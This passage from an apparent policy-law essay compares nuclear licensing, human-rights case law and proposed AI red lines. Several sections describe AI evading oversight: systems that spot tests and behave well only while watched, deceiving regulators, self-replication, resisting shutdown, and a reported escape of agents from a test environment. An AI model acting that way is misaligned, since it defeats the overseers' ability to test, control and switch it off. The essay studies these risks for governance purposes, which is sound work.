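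National regulators interpret these words and had a large part in writing them, since the article derives from an objective that WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, had drawn up for new reactors. To apply it, regulators use the concept of "practical elimination", which dates from 1993 according to the educational page *Practical Elimination*. The Joint Project's *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) definition, under which an engineer may consider a condition practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or if, "with a high level of confidence", it is extremely unlikely to arise.

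Designers first identify the chains of events that could end in an early or large release. In one, the core melts while the reactor is still under high pressure, and molten fuel could burst out and break the containment, the thick shell around the reactor. In another, hydrogen builds up inside the containment and explodes. The designers then look for a way to rule out each chain. Extra valves can release the pressure before the core melts through, and other devices can turn the hydrogen into water before enough builds up to explode.

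Some core melts remain possible, and designers must show that the containment would hold if one occurred. WENRA's *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013) breaks the task down further, with separate positions on subjects including multiple failures, core melts, natural hazards and the deliberate crash of an airliner.

Behind all this is a principle called defence in depth, which the directive divides into five levels:

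1. prevent failures;
2. detect and control those that occur;
3. keep the plant safe with special safety systems;
4. limit a severe accident;
5. protect people outside the plant.

Each level should be as independent of the others as is reasonably practicable, so that one failure does not cause the next.

The company that wants to build the plant bears the burden of proof, so uncertainty counts against it. It must submit a safety demonstration with its application, and the directive's preamble expects it to prove that a large release outside the containment is extremely unlikely. The regulator must have its own budget and expert staff and be separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. It can require corrections, suspend operation or revoke the licence. If a State fails to implement the directive, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice.

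Independence matters because a regulator can have all these powers and not use them. Japan had a nuclear regulator before Fukushima, but a parliamentary inquiry found that it had colluded with the plant's operator and the government and had put off safety measures.

The directive also requires reviews to keep the objective up to date. Operators must reassess their installations at least every ten years in light of new research and experience, and regulators from other countries review how each State handles selected safety topics. WENRA revised its detailed reference levels in 2014 because of Fukushima. Its members wrote them into national rules, and in 2019 a WENRA pilot study compared the improvements at individual plants.

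Severe accidents are so rare that the absence of one in the EU since 2014 proves very little about whether the wording has an effect. Licensing provides better evidence, because a company cannot get a licence by promising to be careful. It has to specify, for example, which valve will open and show that the valve would work.

### Judging States without a target

The European Convention on Human Rights is much less detailed than either of these regimes. Its right to life does not specify how safe people must be, but the Court has held States responsible for failing to control dangerous activities.

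In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, burying nearby slum houses under waste and killing 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Two years earlier, experts had warned that the tip had nothing to prevent such an explosion. New national regulations required a system to vent the gas. The city council failed to install one and opposed a district mayor's attempt to close the tip temporarily.

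In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that States need rules suited to the special features of a dangerous activity, particularly the level of risk to human lives. The rules must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and include procedures for identifying shortcomings. The judges did not say what chance of an explosion at the rubbish tip would have been acceptable. They could rely on Turkey's own technical standards, which the tip had violated from the start, and they thought a gas-extraction system would not have been too expensive. They found a further violation because the criminal courts had given two mayors only suspended fines of about €9.70 for neglecting their duties.

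*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned a natural danger. Mudslides hit the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus in July 2000 and killed eight people. Over the previous year, officials had received four warnings about a damaged protective dam or the lack of observation posts, but they had neither repaired the dam nor set up any posts. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that States have a wide choice of means, especially against natural hazards, so it asked what else Russia had done to protect the town. Russia had done nothing else, and its freedom to choose between measures did not allow it to take none.

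The judges also criticised how Russian courts had treated the victims. To get compensation, the victims had to prove how much of the damage went beyond what the mudslide would have caused anyway. This would have required a complex expert investigation and information that only the authorities had. People harmed by an AI system could easily face the same problem, since the developer holds most of the evidence.

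Both States had clear warnings and did almost nothing. Italy, by contrast, had adopted many measures, which made its case more difficult. Criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste for decades in an area near Naples with about 2.9 million inhabitants. The government argued that nobody had proved a link between this pollution and any particular applicant's illness.

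In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court did not require such proof. Italy had long known about the general risk, and an important part of its duty was to find out how serious it was. If scientific uncertainty had removed the duty, Italy could have escaped responsibility by failing to investigate.

The Court then asked whether Italy had acted with the diligence that such a serious threat required, and whether its response was timely, systematic, coordinated and comprehensive. The judges applied these vague standards to one group of measures after another. Italy's first general law on the problem dated from December 2013, about two decades after the authorities had learned of the dumping. By 2021 testing had still not begun on some of the land identified as at risk. According to a 2019 report, the clean-up was complete at only 3% of the contaminated sites in the whole region,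 including sites with other kinds of pollution. The government had also kept an informer's testimony about the dumping secret from 1997 to 2013.

The judges concluded that the government had not shown the necessary diligence. In effect, once the applicants had established a serious and known risk, Italy had to prove that it had dealt with that risk properly. The judges used the figures to measure progress, although nobody had set a figure for the goal. This partly answers the worry that, without a numerical goal, a court cannot deal with a State that has good policies on paper but poor results.

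The Court had about 4,700 other applicants waiting and was more specific about the remedy than it had been with Switzerland. Italy must draw up a strategy with clear timeframes, create an independent monitoring body and set up a public information platform within two years of the judgment becoming final, a period that is still running.

The judgment is significant, but it may be too early to rely on it heavily. According to FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025), it was the first time the Court had found a violation of the right to life over environmental pollution. Applicants had to show a "real and imminent" risk, and they lost if they could not show that they or their relatives had lived in an officially listed municipality. All three States fell far below any plausible standard, so the cases do not show how the Court would treat a State whose policy is well run but arguably too modest.

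### What the words need around them

The two weapons treaties show that similar words can have very different effects. Judging by all these examples, a qualitative goal needs at least five supporting parts:

- **An interpreter.** Somebody must have the authority to turn the general words into specific requirements, as nuclear regulators do with "large release". Otherwise each party will choose the reading that suits it.
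- **A duty to provide evidence.** The people who run or permit the activity know most about it. If outsiders have to prove the danger, secrecy becomes a good defence.
- **Independent access to the facts.** An inspector must be able to check the evidence on site, and the public must be able to learn about the risks.
- **Consequences before the disaster.** A regulator can refuse a licence while everyone is still alive. A judgment from Strasbourg usually arrives years after the deaths.
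- **A routine for revision.** Someone must regularly update the detailed requirements, so that the goal can stay the same when the technology changes.

Having most of these parts may not be enough. Istanbul had technical rules, an expert report and officials who wanted to close the tip, but nobody who could make the city council act. In Tyrnauz the specialist agency sent three warnings, and the head of the district administration sent another. In both places the authorities had enough information to prevent the deaths, but no obligation to act on it that anyone would enforce in time.

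The evidence for the list is limited, because weapons, reactors and rubbish tips differ in many other ways. I would be surprised if the order of importance were the same for AI.

### Hidden numbers and mature engineering

A sceptic could object that these goals do have numbers. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a threshold of one tonne a year to define some production facilities. It also limits each State's total stock of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, to one tonne, even for permitted purposes. Nuclear engineers routinely calculate probabilities. In 2008 WENRA's members asked their experts to consider quantitative goals to complement the qualitative ones, and EUR (2020), a set of requirements from European electricity companies, contains radiological targets for new plants.

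Meeting the existing numbers is not enough to comply, which shows that they are not the real goals. A State that holds a single gram of sarin for an attack violates the treaty, although it is far below one tonne. The Joint Project notes that an engineer cannot claim practical elimination solely because a calculated probability is below a general cut-off.

A State can adopt the goal before it has the numbers, though the sceptic is right that they are useful and that regulators would make less consistent decisions without them. A State can even be at fault for failing to produce them. Italian law had provided since 2006 for rules on how to assess contaminated farmland, but the government issued them only in 2019. A parliamentary commission warned that inspectors working without these rules might have underestimated some risks and overestimated others. The Court counted the delay against Italy,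 much as it had faulted Switzerland for having no carbon budget.

The objection about engineering is harder to answer. Regulators can ask for "a high level of confidence" because engineers understand fairly well how a reactor core melts and have decades of experience running reactors. Nobody understands advanced AI systems nearly as well, so a goal modelled on Article 8a might require proof that no developer could give.

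However, a licensing system is supposed to treat an immature technology this way. World Nuclear News' *WENRA calls on industry to help expedite reactor design assessments* reports that vendors and some governments are pressing for faster approval of reactor designs that companies want to build many times and in several countries. WENRA replied that the industry should first make sure its designs are mature enough. An unfinished design delays approval, but nobody concludes from the delay that the safety objective is meaningless. For AI, the delay could affect the most valuable products of some of the world's largest companies, so a government might well prefer a weaker goal. That would be a serious political obstacle, but it would not show that the original wording is too vague to apply.

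Some of the examples do not depend on mature engineering either. The waste dumps near Naples were not engineered at all, and scientists did not know exactly whom the dumps had harmed or how. The Court could still require Italy to investigate, warn people and act on what it found, and a State could take the same steps on AI today.

The nuclear model still does not easily account for an AI system that can evade its own safeguards, which a reactor core cannot do. Defence in depth works because a failure at one level does not usually disable the next. An AI system that recognises when people are testing it could pass the tests before its release, behave well while people monitor it, and so mislead those who write the emergency plan. That one ability would weaken several levels at once. Nuclear regulators do consider deliberate attacks, such as the crash of an airliner, but the attacker comes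 from outside the plant. A developer who wanted to prove that loss of control is "practically eliminated" would have to show that the safeguards also hold against the system they are meant to contain.

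## Red lines declared by scientists and campaigners

Scientists cannot bind a State, but they can draft wording that a State may later adopt. The most detailed drafts for AI come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and the West. According to IDAIS, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, where participants called for policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI. Participants in the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, published a list of red lines.

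### Five lines from Beijing

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, each a sentence or two long, and a single word often determines how much a line forbids.

The line on replication and improvement rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Read literally, this requires both, so there is still a breach if an owner approves the copying but leaves all the work to the system. The line covers new AI systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so it also applies to a system that trains an equally capable successor.

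Another red line prohibits AI systems from taking actions to "unduly" increase their power and influence. Almost any useful agent increases its power a little, for example when it requests access to a database. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests a more testable version, which covers any action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". But "substantially" is also vague, and this version would cover a trading program that makes a large profit and reinvests it. The article's other suggestion is better: regulators would describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them.

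The red line on weapons concerns systems that "substantially" increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The statement gives no baseline for measuring that increase, although a model could help a student a great deal and a professional weapons chemist hardly at all. The line also refers to violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which gives it a firmer basis because States have already agreed on what those treaties prohibit.

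The red line for cyberattacks covers systems that can "autonomously" carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It does not cover attacks that a criminal directs step by step with the help of AI.

The line on deception protects the other four by requiring that no system be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross them. Lying to a customer about a refund would not count. Read literally, the line would not cover a single successful deception either, although one could be enough to defeat its purpose if it happened in the test that decides whether a company may release the model.

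The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system is able to do, while the line on power seeking applies to what it does. But a press release about the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the whole list as a ban on developing systems that can do these things. These rules differ in law, because a ban on power-seeking actions alone would let a company sell a system that could seize power, provided that it never did so, whereas a ban on development would put the company in breach before it had sold anything.

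The five lines are also addressed to AI systems, which courts cannot fine. The rest of the statement partly addresses this problem by giving duties to people. Governments should register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. As in nuclear safety, the goal has no number, but a developer might need numbers to prove that it has met it.

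The article on the OECD's website says that developers probably cannot prove this today for many systems built on large language models. It accepts the consequence and argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can manage. This position is consistent, and reactor licensing works the same way. But it would turn five narrow-looking prohibitions into something close to a moratorium on the most capable models. A government might well support a line against self-replication without realising that it had agreed to such a moratorium.

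A fixed list can also miss new dangers. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, calls the Beijing lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains why these five are on the list and others are not. Yi Zeng, one of the co-authors, had signed the Beijing statement himself. The paper proposes deriving the lines from an analysis of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and revising them as new evidence arrives.

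The signatories anticipated part of this objection, since they called the list non-exhaustive and promised to extend it. An open list is less of a problem for a protective goal than for criminal law, where people must be able to know in advance what is illegal. For example, the general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention covered Novichoks before anyone had listed them. Preventing loss of control could similarly be the general goal for AI, with the Beijing lines as examples of what a State must prevent.

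### Venice, Shanghai and London

At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists worked on enforcement and did not extend the list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require developers to prove to their national authorities that no system they build or release will cross red lines "such as" those from the Beijing meeting.

The statement adds early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case before deployment. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training. Auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and monitoring would continue after release. An international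 body would ensure that States adopt minimum safety measures, such as registering models, and experts and safety authorities would keep the list of verified practices up to date.

On paper, this supplies most of the supporting parts that the chemical weapons and nuclear regimes have. The hard part is finding an interpreter that rival countries will accept. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, complains that American institutions write most of the standards for frontier AI, and that terms like "safety case" also serve to protect American companies. She wants tests that third parties can repeat, but expects that people will still disagree about where to draw the red lines.

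The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 returned to red lines, and its statement calls for global, verifiable ones for actions that AI must never take. It also calls for safety assurance from developers and research on systems that are safe by design. The *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, describes the red lines as behavioural. The emphasis had therefore moved from the capabilities that dominate the Beijing list to how systems behave.

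Concordia AI also points out that earlier statements mostly placed the danger in the future, whereas in Shanghai the scientists wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused instead on misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skills would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only States had possessed, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at evaluating them. They listed loss of control among the broader challenges ahead and said that events in cybersecurity should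 serve as a warning about those challenges.

The most recent declaration gives other dangers priority over loss of control. The meeting that produced it was about AI-enabled attacks, so this does not show that the scientists had stopped worrying about loss of control. Still, a government that wanted to do little about loss of control could point to the declaration's priorities.

### A call without a list

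The IDAIS statements come from small groups of invited experts, while the Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public campaign. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 prominent signatories, and the number has since passed 300. The signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

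The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make sure the lines are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". They say the agreement should build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments.

The campaign does not endorse any particular line. Scientists and diplomats are supposed to work out the definitions together, and its website offers only examples. Those concerning how people use AI include bans on:

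- delegating the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- systems that pass themselves off as human;
- generating child sexual abuse material;
- manipulating large populations with systems that are more persuasive than human experts.

The examples concerning the behaviour of AI systems cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can switch off.

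Leaving out a list of red lines makes a call easier to sign. IDAIS names about two dozen signatories of the five Beijing lines, far fewer than have signed the Global Call. This is weak evidence that vagueness attracts support, since the Beijing meeting was by invitation and the campaign collects signatures. The names are better evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, have both signed the Global Call. They work for companies whose products a strict line might prohibit, but neither had to say which line they would accept.

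The campaign then held six workshops in five countries within six months, which were a better test of how far agreement extends. It reports that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. "Independently" is probably too strong, because the campaign organized all the workshops and had already published examples in most of these areas.

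The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) gives a fuller account of one workshop, where 76 experts from 16 countries met in London in December 2025. They came up with seven areas, not six. Manipulation and children's safety formed a single area, and the additional areas were human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure. The Future Society notes that the specific lines had notable support but not full consensus, which suggests that people agree more easily on what red lines should cover than on the lines themselves.

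This workshop's red lines on loss of control are more concrete than those from Beijing. One would ban AI systems from updating their own weights in real time. Others would keep advanced models away from the hardware that runs them and from large financial or cloud computing services, and would ban hidden communication between models. An inspector could check such rules much more easily than a ban on "undue" power.

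But a precise ban on real-time updates would need an exception for ordinary software, such as film recommenders, that may also learn continuously from its users. The participants noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. They also expected governments to claim national security exemptions.

A vague agreement can have value despite these difficulties. States accepted the word "dangerous" in the 1992 climate convention without agreeing on what it meant, and later conferences expressed it as a temperature limit. The Global Call could work the same way if governments created a forum with the authority to define the lines. Without such a forum, each State could sign and keep its own definition.

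### The deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign had asked for. On 24 November, the head of the UN was still urging countries to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would move the target to late 2027. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for international red lines, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). However, UN officials cannot conclude treaties for States.

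The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

The deadline was never realistic for a finished treaty, since negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. The campaign's plan was more modest than its headline demand. It called for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or the launch of negotiations by a group of willing States by the end of 2026. Missing the date therefore shows little about whether red lines can work in law, but it does mean that courts cannot yet rely on an agreed text and that AI systems will continue to improve while diplomats seek one.

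### A ban with conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a single prohibition on developing superintelligence instead of listing red lines. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

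This ban could end, unlike a red line in the usual sense, which applies in all circumstances. Those who want to proceed bear the burden of proof. The ban also doesn't depend on predicting what a dangerous system would do, so it would still apply if superintelligence threatened people in a way that nobody had listed.

However, the statement does not say who would determine that a consensus exists, or how broad it must be. It is also hard to tell when a breach begins. A company may not know before a training run how capable the resulting model will be, and by the time tests show that the model is superintelligent, the prohibited development has already happened. A government could instead judge the company by its purpose, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Several companies have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence, which would make their purpose unusually easy to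 prove. After a ban, they would presumably be more careful about what they said, and inspectors would have to infer the purpose from the size of the training run and the research plans.

### Testing the ban on self-replication

The Global Call's example of a ban on self-replication is close to the Beijing line, with important changes. It would prohibit "the development and deployment" of systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. This wording is clearly addressed to companies, drops the requirement for human assistance, and allows small improvements.

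Both versions target a capability. A legislature could instead ban the act of copying, or include attempts, and this choice would change the result in ordinary cases.

| What happens | Ban on the capability | Ban on attempts and acts | Ban on the act only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a model could copy itself without permission, but it never tries | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| The model tries, and a firewall stops it | Depends on what "capable" means | Breach | No breach |
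| The model copies itself to an outside server without permission | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The firewall is a problem for a ban on the capability because "AI system" can mean the model alone or the model together with its firewall. On the first reading, a model that can copy itself is illegal however well its owner guards it. On the second, the owner can comply by maintaining good security, because the model and firewall together cannot make a copy outside. The broader reading seems more sensible for a model that stays on its developer's computers, but it offers no protection once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without a firewall.

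A ban on the capability has the advantage of applying before anything goes wrong, but it may also cover products already on the market. The Global Call cites a 2024 forecast that AI systems could become able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. If this is roughly right, a treaty could prohibit the leading models on the day it enters into force. Governments would then have to withdraw popular products or ignore the ban, and many would be tempted to ignore it.

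Banning attempts is a reasonable compromise if the rule does not depend on what the system "intended". Criminal courts infer a person's intent from evidence such as messages and preparations, but nobody has a reliable way to do this for an AI model. The rule could instead define an attempt by a visible step, such as sending the model's weights to a computer outside the operator's control.

Both versions require a human's approval but do not specify whose. If a thief steals a model and orders it to spread, a human has explicitly approved every copy. A company could also approve all future copying with a single click. A tighter rule might read: *No one may operate an AI system that can copy itself to computers outside the operator's control, unless a named employee has approved that copy.* This would address both cases but still need separate provisions for published weights and laboratory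 tests.

Even a well-drafted ban would not make every unauthorised copy a human rights violation by the State, just as a burglary does not prove that a country's burglary laws are inadequate. A court would ask whether the State had enacted a suitable prohibition, checked whether companies complied, and reacted to the incident.

### Testing the termination principle

The ban on systems that nobody can switch off comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018. According to the Global Call's website, the guidelines include an obligation to shut down any AI system if people can no longer ensure meaningful human control. The website's own example of the ban would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose such control.

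Under the 2018 version, whoever runs the system commits a breach by failing to act when control is slipping away. This could work while the operator can still shut the system down. But once the system has escaped, the operator may be unable to do so, and courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to do the impossible.

The Global Call's version applies earlier, because it can be breached before anyone loses control. A developer breaches it by building a system without the required safety feature. A regulator could test for that feature by ordering a shutdown drill, although the result would be less informative if the system recognised the drill as one.

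Several of the words still need definitions. "Immediately" could mean within a second for a trading system, while an AI system that controls a power grid may need an hour to hand over safely. "Terminated" might refer to one running program or to every copy. If it means every copy, the line rules out publishing the weights of a powerful model, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, has signed the Global Call. It could do so without contradiction because the termination principle is only an example, but it might not have signed if the principle had been part of the text.

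"Cannot" is the hardest word to interpret when people lose control gradually. Suppose a country's banks come to rely on an AI system for all their payments. An engineer can still turn it off within seconds, but no minister would give the order, because wages and pensions would stop. The system passes the test if "cannot" refers only to technical obstacles. Including practical obstacles would require the banks to keep a working alternative, which would be much more expensive but probably more useful.

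### What a declaration can prove in court

None of these texts binds a State, however famous its signatories. Former presidents have signed the Global Call, but they no longer speak for their countries. The International Court of Justice may consult the writings of leading scholars to determine what the law is, but this means scholars of international law, not computer scientists.

Expert declarations are more useful as evidence of what a State knew. Turkey and Russia lost their cases at the European Court of Human Rights partly because the authorities had received warnings and done almost nothing. After the Shanghai statement, a government could hardly claim it had not been warned that AI systems might undermine human control. The change of tense that Concordia AI noticed could matter because a warning about existing systems calls for a quicker response than one about the distant future.

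This comparison is limited because the experts in Istanbul warned about one rubbish tip and the officials in Tyrnauz about one valley. A declaration that "some AI systems" resist control does not identify which company a ministry should inspect. It could more plausibly trigger a duty to investigate, like the one Italy breached when it failed to find out how dangerous its waste dumps were.

A court should also give a declaration less weight than a scientific assessment. The IPCC reviews thousands of studies, states how confident it is in each finding, and submits its summaries to governments for approval. A declaration contains only what its signatories agree on, and experts who disagree do not sign. The *International AI Safety Report* that Bengio chairs is better evidence here because it reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, and a government's lawyers would certainly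 call one of them as a witness.

Declarations also mix findings with policy. Scientists can investigate whether a model has deceived its testers, but whether society should prohibit all models that could do so is a political question, on which a Turing Award winner has no special authority. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and supports red lines, drew a similar distinction in a speech reported by Communications of the ACM. He said that scientists must share what they know with politicians, and that politicians must work towards agreement on acceptable boundaries.

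Official bodies have begun to notice the scientists' drafts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, cites both the Oxford and the Beijing statements. Being cited brings the statements only slightly closer to becoming law, however. When the European Court of Human Rights narrowed Switzerland's discretion, it relied on climate commitments that States had accepted themselves, and scientists cannot make such commitments for States.

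## What governments have agreed about catastrophic AI risk

Since 2023, governments have endorsed several texts about the dangers of advanced AI. To persuade the European Court of Human Rights to narrow a State's discretion over AI, as it did in the Swiss climate case, a lawyer would have to show a comparable general consensus about loss of control.

"Consensus" can mean very different amounts of agreement. Governments may agree that a danger exists and that they must prevent it, but disagree about where the limit lies. European governments all accept that drunk drivers kill people and have laws against drunk driving, but the blood alcohol limit is zero in Hungary and 0.8 grams per litre in England. On climate change, States accepted both the danger and the need to prevent it in 1992, but did not agree on a temperature limit until the 2010s.

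### Whose agreement counts in Strasbourg

The Court reads the Convention in the light of law and practice in the 46 member States. A State that protects people less than most others do is expected to justify the difference. The judges usually leave each State a wider margin of appreciation if national laws vary greatly.

The European Court of Human Rights also looks beyond Europe and beyond binding law. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about a trade union of municipal workers, the Court relied on international labour standards that Turkey had not fully accepted. It said it was enough for the relevant texts to show a continuous evolution in international law, or in the domestic law of most member States. It also noted that it had used non-binding recommendations before. The Court can therefore take a declaration on AI into account even if nobody could enforce it.

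Consensus does not always decide a case, however. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the judges found that a substantial majority of member States allowed abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did, but they still left Ireland a broad margin of appreciation because the moral question was so sensitive.

Companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading AI models, but neither country is a party to the Convention, and Russia ceased to be one in 2022. None of the three can block a European consensus by refusing to join it. The Strasbourg court gives more weight to a commitment by France or Poland than to one by the United States.

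This helps an applicant less than it might seem. All 46 member States are parties to the Paris Agreement, so the consensus in the Swiss case was both European and nearly worldwide. Judges might hesitate to treat a goal as settled if the governments that host the AI developers reject it, particularly when a European State cannot achieve it alone.

### Bletchley, and the thresholds promised at Seoul

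In November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They said substantial risks come from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

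This wording is remarkably direct for a diplomatic text, and it comes close to describing loss of control. But the signatories did not say how likely a catastrophe was or promise to prevent one. The closest they came to setting a goal was resolving to work together for AI that is safe and supports the good of all, which could apply to any AI system, however simple or powerful. They planned to identify shared risks, study them and develop national policies, while accepting that approaches might differ. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The Declaration is evidence that governments agree the danger exists, but it sets no limits and imposes no duties, so a State that passed no AI law would not have breached it.

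Six months later, in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union went further by agreeing to work out when a frontier AI model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate mitigations. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the Seoul Ministerial Statement was the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help someone outside government to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could "evade human oversight", for instance through deception or by replicating itself.

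The second example is part of what people mean by loss of control, and the signatories committed to working with companies on safeguards against it. They therefore made a modest commitment to prevent the danger as well as recognise it. China attended the summit but did not sign.

The promised thresholds are closer to capability thresholds than their name suggests, since the examples only describe what a model can do. The thresholds are also unfinished. Deceiving a tired employee once and deceiving a national regulator for a year are both ways to evade oversight. A threshold has to distinguish between such cases, and the governments had left that work for later.

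The governments meant to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit's final statement contained no thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. Sixteen companies had made their own promises in Seoul, and several later wrote their own thresholds, but governments did not turn these into a shared standard. In July 2026 the United Nations panel found that developers still defined the thresholds in use, without standardised evaluation or external verification.

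By September 2026 the heads of two of these companies were asking for much the same thing that governments had promised in Seoul. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common global standards for testing models for loss of control. They would have had little reason to ask if the work begun in Seoul had produced a result, and the promise made there has in effect lapsed. The British government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, now plans to seek a single set of global standards when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

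In court, a government could point out that States tried and failed to agree on a limit. An applicant could reply that the same government had accepted in writing that thresholds were needed, and had thought it possible to develop some within a year. Switzerland lost its climate case despite arguing that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget.

### The Security Council and the wider UN in 2026

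Speakers at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 brought up AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same analysis describes a Security Council meeting on 23 September as the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control. The meeting took place two months after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

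France, which held the presidency, had called the meeting. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language news report, summarise what the main powers said. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He wanted States to write common rules within the UN and build a global governance system.

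Barrot's demand is close to a qualitative protective goal. Before a company trains a more capable model, a regulator could try to apply the demand by asking whether anyone can evaluate and control such a model. But it was one minister's position at a briefing, and the other members did not adopt it.

His British colleague, Ed Miliband, said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and that its makers were transparent. He also told the Council that the technology leaders' warnings could not be ignored "because they are right".

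Russia accepted something like the goal of preventing loss of control but rejected a common limit. Its deputy representative said that minimising the risks of AI meant, above all, ensuring human control over what it does. But he insisted that each State should decide on such controls for itself, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus.

Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports a speech in which China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks that arise within AI systems or from their use. He wanted a global governance framework with broad support and the UN as its main channel. He asked States to make sure that humans always keep the final decision, but he was discussing military AI. He also spent much of the speech on access to technology and on what he called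 exclusive "small circles" of countries.

At another Council debate on 24 November, he again defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and warned against stretching national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also notes that China is willing to accept international oversight under the UN. But China has not proposed a point at which an AI system becomes too dangerous to build.

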